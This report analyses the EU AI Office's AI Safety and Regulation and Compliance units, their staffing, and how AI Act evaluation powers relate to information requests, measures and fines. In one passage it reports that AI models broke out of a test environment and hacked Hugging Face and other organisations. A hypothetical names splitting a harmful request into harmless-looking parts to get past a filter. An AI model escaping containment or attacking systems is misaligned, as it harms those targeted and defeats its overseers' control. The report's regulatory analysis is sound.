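# The EU AI Office's AI Safety unit and Regulation and Compliance unit: the separation of evaluation from enforcement

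## The AI Office, its units and its powers over AI models

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the European Union's executive, that supervises the companies behind general-purpose AI models such as those that power ChatGPT. It does this under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The Office is Directorate A of DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, and has six units. The AI Safety unit (A3) tests and assesses the most capable models and works on their compliance. The Regulation and Compliance unit (A2) coordinates how the Act is applied and contributes to investigations and sanctions. Many observers see this as a split between technical evaluators and enforcers, though how accurate that is depends largely on what kind of body the Office is.

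### A directorate inside the Commission

The European Commission wanted to start preparing for the AI Act before it became law, so it created the AI Office soon after the EU's legislators reached a political agreement on the Act on 8 December 2023. Commissioner Thierry Breton signed the Commission's *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office* (2024) on 24 January 2024, and it took effect on 21 February. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

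Article 1 of the decision makes the Office part of the "administrative structure" of DG CONNECT. Under the preamble, it follows the Commission's internal processes and comes under the department's annual management plan. Its officials come from the department's existing staff, and the Digital Europe Programme, an EU funding scheme, pays for its other staff and its operations. In law, then, the Office is the Commission. It has no legal personality of its own, so it cannot sign a contract or adopt a binding decision in its own name. When a company is fined, the Commission takes the decision and the Office does the preparatory work.

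The Commission's decision founding the AI Office tasks it with investigating possible infringements of the rules on general-purpose AI models by collecting complaints and alerts, helping to prepare Commission decisions, and conducting evaluations. The decision treats evaluation as one way of investigating, so the Commission clearly did not begin with evaluation and enforcement as separate functions in mind. The decision does not mention units, however, and cannot settle how the Office's staff divide the work today.

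The Office also promotes AI. Under the same decision, it must support the accelerated development and use of trustworthy AI and contribute to the EU's competitiveness, and most of its units exist for that purpose. Some of the testing expertise is elsewhere in the Commission, and the decision has the Office work with the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a Commission research centre, on evaluating and testing models.

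### Six units and one director

The Commission presented the Office's internal organisation on 29 May 2024, with 16 June as the starting date, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). There were five units at first. A sixth, for health, had joined them by the time of data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*, an account from about a year after the launch. The list on the European Commission's *European AI Office* page now runs as follows:

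- Excellence in AI and Robotics
- Regulation and Compliance
- AI Safety
- AI Innovation and Policy Coordination
- AI for Societal Good
- AI in Health and Life Science

Two advisers stand beside the units, a Lead Scientific Adviser and an adviser for international affairs.

All six units answer to one director. Lucilla Sioli, previously the Commission's director for AI and digital industry, became head of the Office in June 2024, as Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) reported. Kilian Gross, a lawyer whose team drafted the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, has run Regulation and Compliance since 16 June 2024, according to a biography from the privacy association IAPP, *Kilian Gross*. An undated biography from the data protection conference CPDP, *Kilian Gross*, also lists him as Deputy Director of the AI Office. If he still holds both posts,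 the head of the unit that contributes to sanctions is also second in command of the directorate where the evaluators work.

The people in these posts may have changed. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in December 2025 that a recent departure would bring further changes in the Office's leadership, and DG CONNECT's current organisation chart dates from 1 June 2026. The reporting line matters more than who holds the posts. A test result from A3 and a penalty file from A2 both go to the same director, then to the same department head and commissioner.

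The AI Safety unit had no head for the first year and a half after the AI Office opened. On 19 December 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy, would take the post. By then the EU's rules for general-purpose models had applied for more than four months. The post of Lead Scientific Adviser took longer to fill. Applications closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced in August 2026 that it had chosen Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford. He supports the Office's scientific work on models, including testing and evaluation.

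### How many evaluators there are

Published staff numbers for the Office are easy to misread because they come from different months and some cover the whole Office while others cover only the AI Safety unit.

In May 2024 the Commission said that the Office would employ more than 140 people, a number it took about two years to reach. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that in the autumn of 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. It attributed the delay to low pay by the standards of AI companies, a hiring process that takes months, a requirement of EU citizenship and pressure to balance nationalities. In the spring of 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office employed more than 140 people, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140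 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Over 40 of them worked in the AI Safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Commission's web page still says "more than 125", which appears to be the 2025 figure.

On 28 July 2026, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave a lower figure of 36 for the evaluation unit. Two months later the New York Times gave about 40, as Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. A few departures, or a different way of counting temporary staff, could explain the gap between 36 and "over 40". About 40 is the sensible figure to use. Stan's headline also wrongly presents the 36 as the team that enforces the Act, when they are the staff of one unit. Regulation and Compliance has its own staff and its own role in investigations.

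ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press story of 31 July by Sam McNeil, reported that the EU was expanding the AI Office by 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. This probably does not mean that the evaluation team of 36 has doubled. The European Commission estimated in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to amend the AI Act, that it would need the equivalent of 53 full-time posts for two new tasks. One was to oversee certain AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, where the same company makes the product and the underlying model or where the product is part of a very large online platform. The other was to run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can try out AI systems. The Commission expected to fill 15 of the posts by moving existing staff, which leaves 38. Nobody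 has publicly connected the two numbers, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. If they are connected, most of the newcomers will supervise products, and the group that tests models remains at about 40.

That is a small group for the job. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models but does not enforce a law like the AI Act, had about 250 employees in August 2025, around 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. At least two people had left the AI Office for the institute that year. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in late 2024 that the EU's safety and compliance units needed at least 200 staff between them. Any plan to separate evaluators from enforcers has to account for the small staff, because if a technical specialist may work for only one side, the other side has to find someone else.

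### What the Office supervises

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and companies can build it into a wide range of products, including AI agents. The European Commission's statement of 3 August 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, uses similar wording. The AI Act places duties on the model's provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. Every provider must keep certain documentation for the authorities and for the firms that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

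Providers of the most advanced models have further duties because of systemic risk, the Act's term for a risk of large-scale harm from such models. The Commission's examples are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over the model, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The AI Safety unit focuses on these most advanced models.

In this report, *evaluation* means testing or examining a model to establish its capabilities, its risks or its compliance with the Act. The term covers both an experiment that a Commission scientist runs on a publicly available chatbot and a *formal evaluation*, which is one under Article 92 of the Act. *Enforcement* means using legal powers to demand information, order measures or impose fines. The two activities are closer than the units' names suggest, because a formal evaluation relies on a legal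 power over the provider.

### The powers since August 2026

The duties on model providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has had four main powers. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) outlines the first three, and the OECD's catalogue of AI policies gives the ceiling on fines.

- **Information (Article 91).** The Commission can require a provider to hand over documentation and other information about its model.
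- **Formal evaluation (Article 92).** The Commission can evaluate the model itself and, where necessary, require access to it.
- **Measures (Article 93).** The Commission can call on a provider to correct a problem, and in the last resort can keep the model off the EU market.
- **Fines (Article 101).** The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

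Virkkunen said in her parliamentary reply that, from August, companies would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models. Until then, the evaluators had depended largely on what companies chose to show them, and their findings could not lead to a fine.

The Office also receives information from other sources. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises it and can send it a formal warning about a model. The Commission has opened a tool for whistleblowers at AI companies and a channel for firms that build on another company's model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules. It promises to treat reports made through either one confidentially, which protects the sender against outsiders but leaves open who within the Office may read a report and what they may do with it.

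The powers arrived as AI companies were disclosing that their models had hacked other organisations. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 31 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. According to the New York Times report that Uuk summarises, it was unclear whether the Act could be enforced over the Hugging Face breach, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. In both cases the companies had information about their models that a European evaluator would badly want. Hungary has since proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories, which would bring evaluators much closer to that information.

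A company has a reason to show evaluators less if it expects everything they see to reach the people who draft fines. But the Commission has little use for an evaluator who finds a dangerous model and may not tell anyone with the power to act. Does the Office keep its enforcement staff from seeing what its evaluators learn, and should it?

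## How the two units divide the work

The idea that one unit evaluates AI models and the other enforces the law comes from the Commission's May 2024 announcement of the AI Office's structure. The Commission's later vacancy notices for both units describe the work in more detail. According to the notices, the AI Safety unit tests models and also monitors compliance, prepares formal demands for information and investigates possible violations. The Regulation and Compliance unit shares the enforcement work on models and is responsible for most of the rest of the AI Act.

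### The announcement of May 2024

The Commission described the work of the two units in *Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*, an announcement reposted by CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain. Regulation and Compliance would coordinate the application and enforcement of the Act with the member states, contribute to investigations, and administer sanctions. AI Safety would identify the systemic risks of very capable models, look for ways to reduce them, and work on approaches to evaluation and testing.

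Two days later, Jackson (2024) put this more sharply in *What is the EU's AI Office?*, published on the technology site TechRepublic. Jackson wrote that Regulation and Compliance staff would carry out investigations and administer sanctions, while AI Safety would develop testing frameworks. Jackson also suggested that the new unit might be a response to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others had founded. The comparison strengthens the impression of a split, because Britain's institute does not enforce rules.

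The Commission's announcement divided the work between the units only loosely. The Commission wrote that Regulation and Compliance would "contribute to" investigations, which leaves room for others to work on them too. It described AI Safety's role in testing as a matter of "approaches", meaning methods, and did not say which unit would run the tests. It gave the most important tasks to the Office as a whole: testing and evaluating models, requesting information and applying sanctions. A company reading the announcement in 2024 could not have told which unit would request its documents. The Commission's web page on the Office names the units but still lists the tasks for the whole Office. Like the founding decision, it counts evaluations as part of investigating infringements.

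The units' histories may also explain why the common reading caught on. Euronews reported in March 2024 that two policy units in DG CONNECT, A1 and A2, were doing the AI Office's work until the Act's formal adoption. The AI Safety unit came later and drew early attention for its scientists. According to Transformer, its first staff member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, and other recruits came from Google and Britain's AI Security Institute. Because the new unit was full of technical people and a lawyer headed the older policy unit, the two looked like separate teams of evaluators and enforcers.

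### The vacancy notices from 2024 to 2026

Commission vacancy notices usually open with a paragraph about the unit or the Office and then list the tasks of the post. The opening paragraph is often more useful than the task list for understanding what a unit does. For example, one of the best descriptions of the AI Safety unit is in a notice for a post managing calendars and files.

When the European Commission was recruiting lawyers for the AI Office in December 2024, it described the units' roles in *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2024). AI Safety was responsible for the technological side of AI safety and for "implementing rules on general-purpose AI models". Regulation and Compliance would ensure that the whole Act was applied and enforced coherently across the EU. The Commission advertised the posts for the AI Office in general and asked applicants which units they preferred,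 rather than reserving the lawyers for Regulation and Compliance. In the accompanying news release, *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024), it likewise told applicants that they would join one of several units.

Most of the notices for individual units share a title and can be distinguished only by month and post. The European Commission's *Make a Difference* (May 2025) advertised for a team leader in Regulation and Compliance. In it, the Commission stated explicitly that the two units work together to implement and enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It said Regulation and Compliance contributed by facilitating the code of practice, which model providers can use to demonstrate compliance with the Act.

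Most of the Regulation and Compliance unit's other work in the May notice concerned the Act as a whole. The unit prepared implementing legislation and guidance, set up the Act's advisory bodies, worked with national authorities, followed the drafting of technical standards and ran a help desk for businesses. The advertised team leader would work on high-risk systems, the uses of AI subject to the Act's strictest requirements, and on how the Act fits with product safety law. The team would include technical experts as well as lawyers and policy officers.

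The notice that fits the common reading worst dates from August 2025. In European Commission's *Make a Difference* (2025), an advertisement for an administrative agent in AI Safety, the Commission wrote that the unit develops testing protocols and assesses models' capabilities and risks. It then added a list of tasks that many people would expect to find in the other unit:

- working directly with leading AI providers on compliance
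- monitoring compliance with the code of practice
- preparing Commission decisions that request documentation and information
- preparing other enforcement measures, "such as investigating possible violations"

The unit also responds to alerts about systemic risks and leads the design of model cards, which are standard summaries of a model's properties. Even the administrative agent would file enforcement-related documents.

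According to the two notices from 2025, Regulation and Compliance helped create the code of practice, and AI Safety checks whether companies follow it. This is nearly the reverse of how the two units' roles are usually described.

In December 2025 the Commission advertised for someone in Regulation and Compliance to lead the Office's communications. The notice, again titled *Make a Difference* (European Commission, 2025), repeats the May 2024 description of the unit almost word for word, saying that it contributes to investigations and administers sanctions. The unit also handles the rules on prohibited uses of AI, the review of the Act's list of high-risk uses, and relations with national authorities. The description does not mention general-purpose models by name, but one of the unit's tasks concerns them directly. It develops the approach to copyright with another directorate, and every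 model provider must have a copyright policy.

According to both 2025 notices for Regulation and Compliance, the unit also works closely with the director to coordinate the administration of the Office's staff and money. The unit that administers sanctions therefore has some influence over the resources of the unit that tests models, which matters for the evaluators' independence. The extent of this influence is unclear, because coordinating a budget can mean anything from setting priorities to compiling figures.

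Three more notices followed in July 2026, shortly before the Commission's powers over model providers took effect. *Make a Difference* (European Commission, 2026) describes a post for a legal officer in Regulation and Compliance who would carry out compliance assessments, help to detect and investigate infringements, and advise on procedure. The post would also involve developing the Office's enforcement procedures and internal workflows, so some of the rules on how the units cooperate may still have been unwritten then.

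Another notice, also titled *Make a Difference* (European Commission, 2026), was for an administrative assistant in the same unit. One key task might be to help recruit staff for enforcement under Article 75 of the Act, which covers the Office's supervision of certain AI systems. The Commission wanted legal, technical, operational and administrative staff for this work.

The largest recruitment was for both units. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited people to join "the enforcement team", with about 40 contract posts expected during 2027 if the budget allows. Successful applicants will mainly go to Regulation and Compliance or AI Safety, depending on their strengths and the Office's needs. The total is close to the 38 additional staff mentioned in press reports from the same month. If these are the same posts, some of the 38 may test models, because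 the call covers model evaluations as well as the supervision of AI systems.

The call has four profiles: technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. A technology specialist may develop benchmarks, evaluate models and systems, and investigate potential infringements. An operations specialist may track the Office's dealings with the AI providers it supervises. A paralegal may organise evidence, manage case files and schedule evaluations. The Commission did not split any of the profiles into separate evaluation and enforcement roles.

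### Which unit has which task

The table shows where the Commission placed each task in the 2024 announcement and in six of the notices. The brackets show which unit the document describes. "Office" means the Commission gave the task to the AI Office without choosing a unit, and a dash means it did not mention the task. A dash in a notice about one unit is weak evidence about the other unit's tasks, since the Commission had no reason to list them there.

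| Task | May 2024 (both) | Dec 2024 (both) | May 2025 (A2) | Aug 2025 (A3) | Dec 2025 (A2) | July 2026, legal officer (A2) | July 2026, joint call (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on general-purpose models overall | Office | A3 | A2 and A3 | A3 | – | Office | A2 and A3 |
| Testing methods | A3 | Office | – | A3 | – | Office | A2 and A3 |
| Model assessment | Office | Office | – | A3 | – | – | A2 and A3 |
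| Contact with model providers | Office | Office | – | A3 | – | Office | A2 and A3 |
| Code of practice | Office | Office | A2 (development) | A3 (monitoring) | – | A2 (contribution) | A2 and A3 |
| Information requests | Office | Office | – | A3 | – | Office | Office |
| Investigations | A2 (contribution) | Office | – | A3 | A2 (contribution) | A2 | A2 and A3 |
| Sanctions | A2 | – | – | – | A2 | Office | Office |
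| High-risk and prohibited systems | – | – | A2 | – | A2 | Office | Office |
| National authorities | A2 | Office | A2 | – | A2 | A2 | A2 and A3 |

Investigations are listed under both units. Information requests, which are an enforcement power, are named only under AI Safety. The Commission never gave model testing to Regulation and Compliance alone, or sanctions to AI Safety.

In the entries for the joint call, "A2 and A3" means that the Commission may place a person with that task in either unit. This does not prove that both units will run model evaluations, and the Commission may well send most of the people who can run them to AI Safety.

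### Multi-disciplinary case teams

The phrase "multi-disciplinary case teams" is the best indication of how the AI Office intends to work, though it predates the units' current structure. It appears in a description of the technology specialist job, one of two roles in the first recruitment round, which the Commission opened in March 2024 for specialists and administrative assistants. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wrote on its website artificialintelligenceact.eu that the Office could investigate potential infringements as part of such teams, and that a recruit with the right experience might conduct both evaluations and investigations.

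The Commission's own text, preserved in University of Groningen's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office* (2024), supports this account. It lists a technology specialist's tasks, which include running technical model assessments and evaluations and "carrying out investigations". Charalambous (2024), a head of unit in the Commission's personnel department, took the same approach in a May 2024 letter asking the member states for 20 national experts to work in a multi-disciplinary team: six technology specialists, seven legal officers and seven policy specialists.

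A case team is a group of people from different professions who work on one case, usually one company or one suspected infringement. Suppose the Office suspects that a provider has done too little to stop its model from helping with cyberattacks. A technology specialist would test what the model can do and how easily its safeguards fail. A legal officer would work out which duty the provider may have broken and what evidence the Commission needs to prove it. A paralegal would keep the file in order and track the deadlines. These tasks come from the notices.

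The AI Office may have taken the idea of case teams from the Platforms directorate, the part of DG CONNECT that enforces EU law on large online platforms. Both the 2024 and the 2026 calls evidently reuse that directorate's recruitment text, because they refer to a database of people interested in working for "the Platforms directorate".

The Commission mentioned case teams before the units existed, and again in the December 2024 notice for lawyers and two of the July 2026 notices. Under the joint call, both technology specialists and legal officers work in these teams to investigate potential infringements, sometimes jointly with the member states.

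The notices leave open whether a case team may draw its members from both units. If it may, a scientist from AI Safety and a lawyer from Regulation and Compliance will work on the same case. If every team stays inside one unit, AI Safety will need its own lawyers and investigators for cases about models. Either way, the person who tests the model works with the person who builds the case, so the division into two units does not keep evaluation and enforcement apart. The lawyer would normally see the test results, though whether the law limits how those results may be used is a separate question.

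Some evaluation may still happen outside any case, because the technology specialists also develop benchmarks, follow the market and watch for new risks. Tests they run for those purposes need not begin with a suspicion about a company. The Office could in principle keep someone who ran such a test off a later case against the same provider, but the notices contain no sign of such a rule. The calls for lawyers in 2024 and for both units in 2026 mention rules on conflicts of interest, without indicating that earlier evaluation work would count as a conflict.

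### A division by function or by subject

The two units can be understood as dividing their work either by function or by subject and expertise. On the first reading, AI Safety finds out what models can do and Regulation and Compliance decides what to do about it. On the second, AI Safety handles the most capable models from the first test to the investigation, while Regulation and Compliance handles the rest of the Act and supplies legal and procedural work that both units need.

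The assignment of sanctions is the best evidence that the two units divide their work by function. The Commission gave sanctions to Regulation and Compliance in May 2024 and again in December 2025, and has never mentioned them in a description of AI Safety. A file on a model might therefore pass from AI Safety to Regulation and Compliance before the Commission imposes a fine. The Commission did not explain what administering sanctions involves, so the significance of this division is unclear. It could mean deciding whether to propose a fine and drafting the decision, which would give Regulation and Compliance real control over punishment. It could also mean running the procedure once AI Safety has established the facts, which would be mostly a supporting role.

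The AI Safety unit's staff is mostly technical, which also gives this reading some support. But a technical background does not make someone a neutral evaluator, and a regulator that has to investigate software companies needs engineers too.

The notices fit a division by subject much better than one between evaluation and enforcement. If AI Safety only evaluated, it would have no reason to prepare Commission decisions demanding information or to check compliance with the code of practice. If Regulation and Compliance only enforced, it would not need technical experts on high-risk systems. The plan to hire technical staff for supervision under Article 75 also supports this reading, since the Commission was organising that recruitment from Regulation and Compliance. Each unit seems to be gathering the mix of skills its part of the Act requires.

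*European Union, AI Office*, a page on the job board of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, also describes AI Safety as the unit that implements and enforces the Act's section on general-purpose models. The charity may have relied on the Commission's own descriptions, so this is not independent confirmation. It does show that not everyone who follows the Office closely sees one unit as the evaluator and the other as the enforcer.

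The units' subjects overlap. Both cover the rules on general-purpose models, and copyright, which concerns all such models, belongs to Regulation and Compliance. Most likely, AI Safety leads on systemic risk, where testing matters most, and Regulation and Compliance has a larger part in the duties that depend on documents and legal interpretation. The Commission has not set out the boundary in the notices, and the boundary may vary from case to case.

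The notices describe how the Commission intended the units to work. It wrote them to attract applicants, and it hedged them by saying that tasks "may include" the ones listed and, in the joint call, by reserving the right to give a recruit a different job title and description. It also reuses old text, so the December 2025 sentence about sanctions may be weak evidence of how the units worked that month.

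A bigger problem is that the notices, even those of July 2026, came out before enforcement began. In August 2025, a year before it could enforce the rules on general-purpose models, the Commission wrote that AI Safety prepares decisions requesting information. In the same notice, it sought someone to manage the head of unit's correspondence, although the unit still had no head. In the first cases, Regulation and Compliance may take over investigations that the Commission once described as AI Safety's work, or AI Safety may keep a case until the fine.

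In its notices from March 2024 to July 2026, the Commission consistently recruited technical staff who would both evaluate models and investigate companies. An information barrier between the two existing units would therefore leave evaluators and investigators together inside AI Safety, while making it harder for AI Safety to work with the unit that administers sanctions. To keep test results away from the people who build cases, the Commission would have to divide the AI Safety unit or move its enforcement work elsewhere.

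## Whether evaluators' findings can be used for enforcement

The Commission may use what its evaluators learn about a model as evidence for a fine. Nothing in the AI Act prevents this, and one of the Act's enforcement powers could not work unless evaluators shared their findings. The Act protects the findings mainly from outsiders. The AI Office may also have internal rules on which staff can open which files, but these are much harder to determine from outside than the law is.

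### Four kinds of separation

People who call the Office's evaluators and enforcers separate can mean any of four things.

- **Tasks.** The people who evaluate models do not also investigate companies or prepare penalties.
- **Management.** Evaluators and enforcers answer to different superiors, so nobody with a stake in a case can tell an evaluator what to test or how to word the result.
- **Information.** An information barrier stops the evaluators' findings from reaching the enforcers.
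- **Use.** Enforcers may read the findings, but a use restriction forbids them to rely on the findings for a stated purpose, such as a fine.

An organisation can have one of these kinds of separation without the others. Suppose a regulator's testing and penalties teams have separate tasks and managers, but keep everything they know about a company in one shared file. The penalties team can then copy a test result straight into a draft decision. Having separate managers doesn't protect a company that fears a fine for what it shows the testers.

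A regulator could also have a single team that tests, investigates and drafts penalties, under a law that forbids it to cite anything a company showed it voluntarily. The law restricts only how the team uses the information, but it still gives the company some protection, and how much depends on its wording. If it covers only the test result itself, an investigator who has read the result knows what to ask for next and can formally request the same facts in a form they may cite. An information barrier between evaluators and investigators prevents this, but it also leaves the investigator unaware of a danger that a colleague has already found.

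An information barrier between two teams also depends on who manages them. If one director reads both teams' papers and decides which cases to open, the findings influence enforcement even when no document passes between the teams. The Office's two units share a director, so a barrier between the units alone would not prevent this.

### From a dialogue to a formal request

In a hypothetical case, a provider has released a very capable model. Before the release, its staff found that the model would help plan a break-in to a hospital's computer network if the user split the request into harmless-looking parts. They added a filter that catches most such attempts but not all.

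The Office would probably hear of this first in a technical compliance dialogue, meaning talks with the provider about how it assesses and reduces risks. The European Commission's 2026 FAQ, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls these talks "a first tool of choice". The Office has held them since 2025. It planned to continue and perhaps intensify them after August 2026, and to use its formal powers where the talks "are not sufficient".

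The Act has no article on technical compliance dialogues, so it has no rule on what the Commission may do with what it learns in them. The FAQ contains no promise about this either. It does show that the dialogues inform enforcement, because someone has to decide whether a dialogue was sufficient, and that requires knowing what the provider disclosed. If the provider in the invented case mentions the hospital problem and then does little about it, its own disclosure becomes the reason for the next step.

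That step would normally be a request under Article 91, which covers the provider's documentation and anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance, according to the text of *Article 91* on the legal website RGPD. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 91* page. Before sending it, the Office may hold a *structured dialogue* with the provider. The Act provides for this dialogue, which has legal consequences for the time limit on fines, although in practice it resembles a technical compliance dialogue.

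A case can also start with the scientific panel. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel may send the Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The alert must give reasons and describe the facts. In the invented case, a panel member might read an academic paper on the weakness and persuade colleagues to send an alert.

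*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's rules. A simple majority of the panel's members must support an alert. The Office then has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 or close the matter. If it asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the answer arrives. When the Office acts, three panel members (a rapporteur and two contributors) advise the Commission on the measures. The same panel of scientists can therefore issue an alert and help shape the response, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Act separates science from enforcement.

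### Access to the model and the formal evaluation

Documents may not settle whether the filter works. For that the Office needs the model, and Article 92 allows it to conduct a formal evaluation. It must first consult the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, contains two grounds for an evaluation:

- **Compliance:** to assess whether the provider meets its obligations, where the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
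- **Systemic risk:** to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a qualified alert.

An evaluation on the compliance ground is part of enforcement by definition. Whoever orders it must also have read the provider's answers to the information request in order to judge them insufficient.

The systemic risk ground looks more like scientific inquiry, because the Office can use it without suspecting anyone of breaking a rule. The EU's legislators attached the same powers to both grounds, although this one would have been the obvious place to protect evaluations from use in penalty cases if they had wanted to. Every request for access must also mention the fines for refusing it, including a request that opens a risk investigation.

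Before requesting access, the Office may again invite the provider to a structured dialogue, this time about its internal testing, its safeguards and its other measures against systemic risk. In the hypothetical case, the provider would then have to decide whether to mention that its own staff had found the problem before release.

The Commission then adopts a decision requiring access. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), referred to here as the 2026 procedural regulation, requires the decision to specify the technical means, the conditions and the time limit. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The decision can cover the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the computers that host it,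 and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Evaluators can receive every level of access the provider's own employees have, and more.

The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, so that the provider cannot watch the tests and prepare for the next one. The regulation has no similar barrier to keep information about the tests from the Commission's own lawyers.

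The Commission may run the evaluation itself or appoint outside experts to do it. The experts act on the Commission's behalf and must keep the sensitive information they receive available to it, so hiring them does not keep the findings from enforcers, though it may change who sees the raw results first.

### Measures and commitments

If the evaluators find that one attempt in ten gets past the filter, the European Commission may make the requests listed on its *Article 93* page. It can ask the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which set out documentation and copyright duties for all providers and rules on representatives for providers outside the EU. It can also ask the provider to take measures to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

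The Commission may request risk reduction where a formal evaluation "has given rise to serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. A complete information barrier between evaluators and the staff who order measures would make this power unusable, because the people preparing the request could not show that the condition was met. Such a barrier would therefore require either an amendment to the Act or an exception for dangerous findings. The Act does not make fines conditional on an evaluation, however, so the Commission could in theory leave test results out of penalty cases and still use all its powers.

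A provider of a model with systemic risk can try to end the matter before the request by offering commitments in a structured dialogue, for example to rebuild the filter and have outsiders test it. The Commission may make the commitments binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, an article on the legal website Lawfare, Christoph (2026) compared this with EU competition law, under which companies can settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. Most of the useful findings may well end this way, with a repair and no penalty.

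Under the 2026 procedural regulation, the Commission may order interim measures in urgent cases before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. It needs only a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning one that looks sound at first sight. An evaluator's early result is the most likely source of such a finding, so a rule that slowed the sharing of results with the lawyers would delay urgent action.

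### Proceedings and the fine

To impose a fine, the Commission follows a more formal procedure. It opens proceedings against the provider and later sends it preliminary findings, which set out the suspected infringement. The provider then has at least 21 days to send a written reply of no more than 50 pages, plus supporting evidence. After sending the findings, the Commission must also give the provider access to its file on request.

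Under its right of access, the provider receives every document that the Commission mentions in the preliminary findings, with business secrets redacted. A small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see nearly all the rest without redactions, under terms that the Commission sets. Neither the provider nor these experts can see internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel. The Commission must therefore hand over a test report that it cites against the provider, but it might not have to disclose an internal note in which the evaluator doubted the test's method.

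If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the proceedings. It may reopen them if, for example, the provider breaks its commitments, the decision to close relied on misleading information, or the systemic risks of the model change significantly. A new test result could show any of these.

A fine also requires that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The European Commission's *Article 101* page sets out four kinds of conduct that qualify:

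- infringing the relevant provisions of the Act
- failing to comply with an information request under Article 91, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
- failing to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation

The evaluators' finding can lead to a fine in two ways. The Commission can cite it as proof that the provider neglected its duty to reduce systemic risks, or use it to justify requesting a measure and then fine the provider for ignoring the request. In the second case, the Commission may not need to prove that the provider was already breaking the rules at the time of the test.

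The requirement of intention or negligence also gives a provider the most reason to withhold evidence of what it knew. A test can show that the filter fails, but not whether the provider knew. The best evidence of that is the provider's own testing before the release, which the Office may ask about in a structured dialogue and which the provider may already have mentioned in a technical compliance dialogue. Discussing internal tests openly can therefore harm a provider more in a penalty case than the Commission's own experiment.

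A provider that misleads the Office in a technical compliance dialogue probably can't be fined for giving misleading information, because the wording of Article 101 fits answers to formal requests much better than remarks in informal talks. The remark could still be evidence of what the provider knew.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini noted on its blog WSGR Data Advisor in August 2026. A worrying test result for one of these models may therefore exist well before the provider has an obligation that the Commission could fine it for breaching. The firm also advised companies to prepare a procedure for answering requests for documents or access, including legal review and accuracy checks, so it plainly expects the Commission to use the answers.

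### The maximum fine for refusing access

Article 101 applies its ceiling of 3% of turnover or €15 million to all four kinds of conduct. Christoph wrote in Lawfare that a provider risks at most 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for failing to comply with an information request or denying access for an evaluation, but Article 101 contains no such lower ceiling.

The lower ceiling seems to come from a different article. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* places it in Article 99(5), which covers incorrect, incomplete or misleading information given to national authorities or to notified bodies, the organisations that certify certain high-risk products. Christoph put 3% of Alphabet's turnover at more than €9 billion, so the mistake would cut the company's maximum fine for denying evaluators access by more than €6 billion.

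Since July 2026 the lower ceiling has applied to some of the AI Office's work, though not to its work on models. The final text of the Digital Omnibus on EUR-Lex gives the Office powers over certain AI systems. A company that gives the Office misleading information about one of those systems faces the fine in Article 99(5). If it misleads the Office about the underlying model in answer to a formal request, it faces a fine under Article 101, where the ceiling is three times higher.

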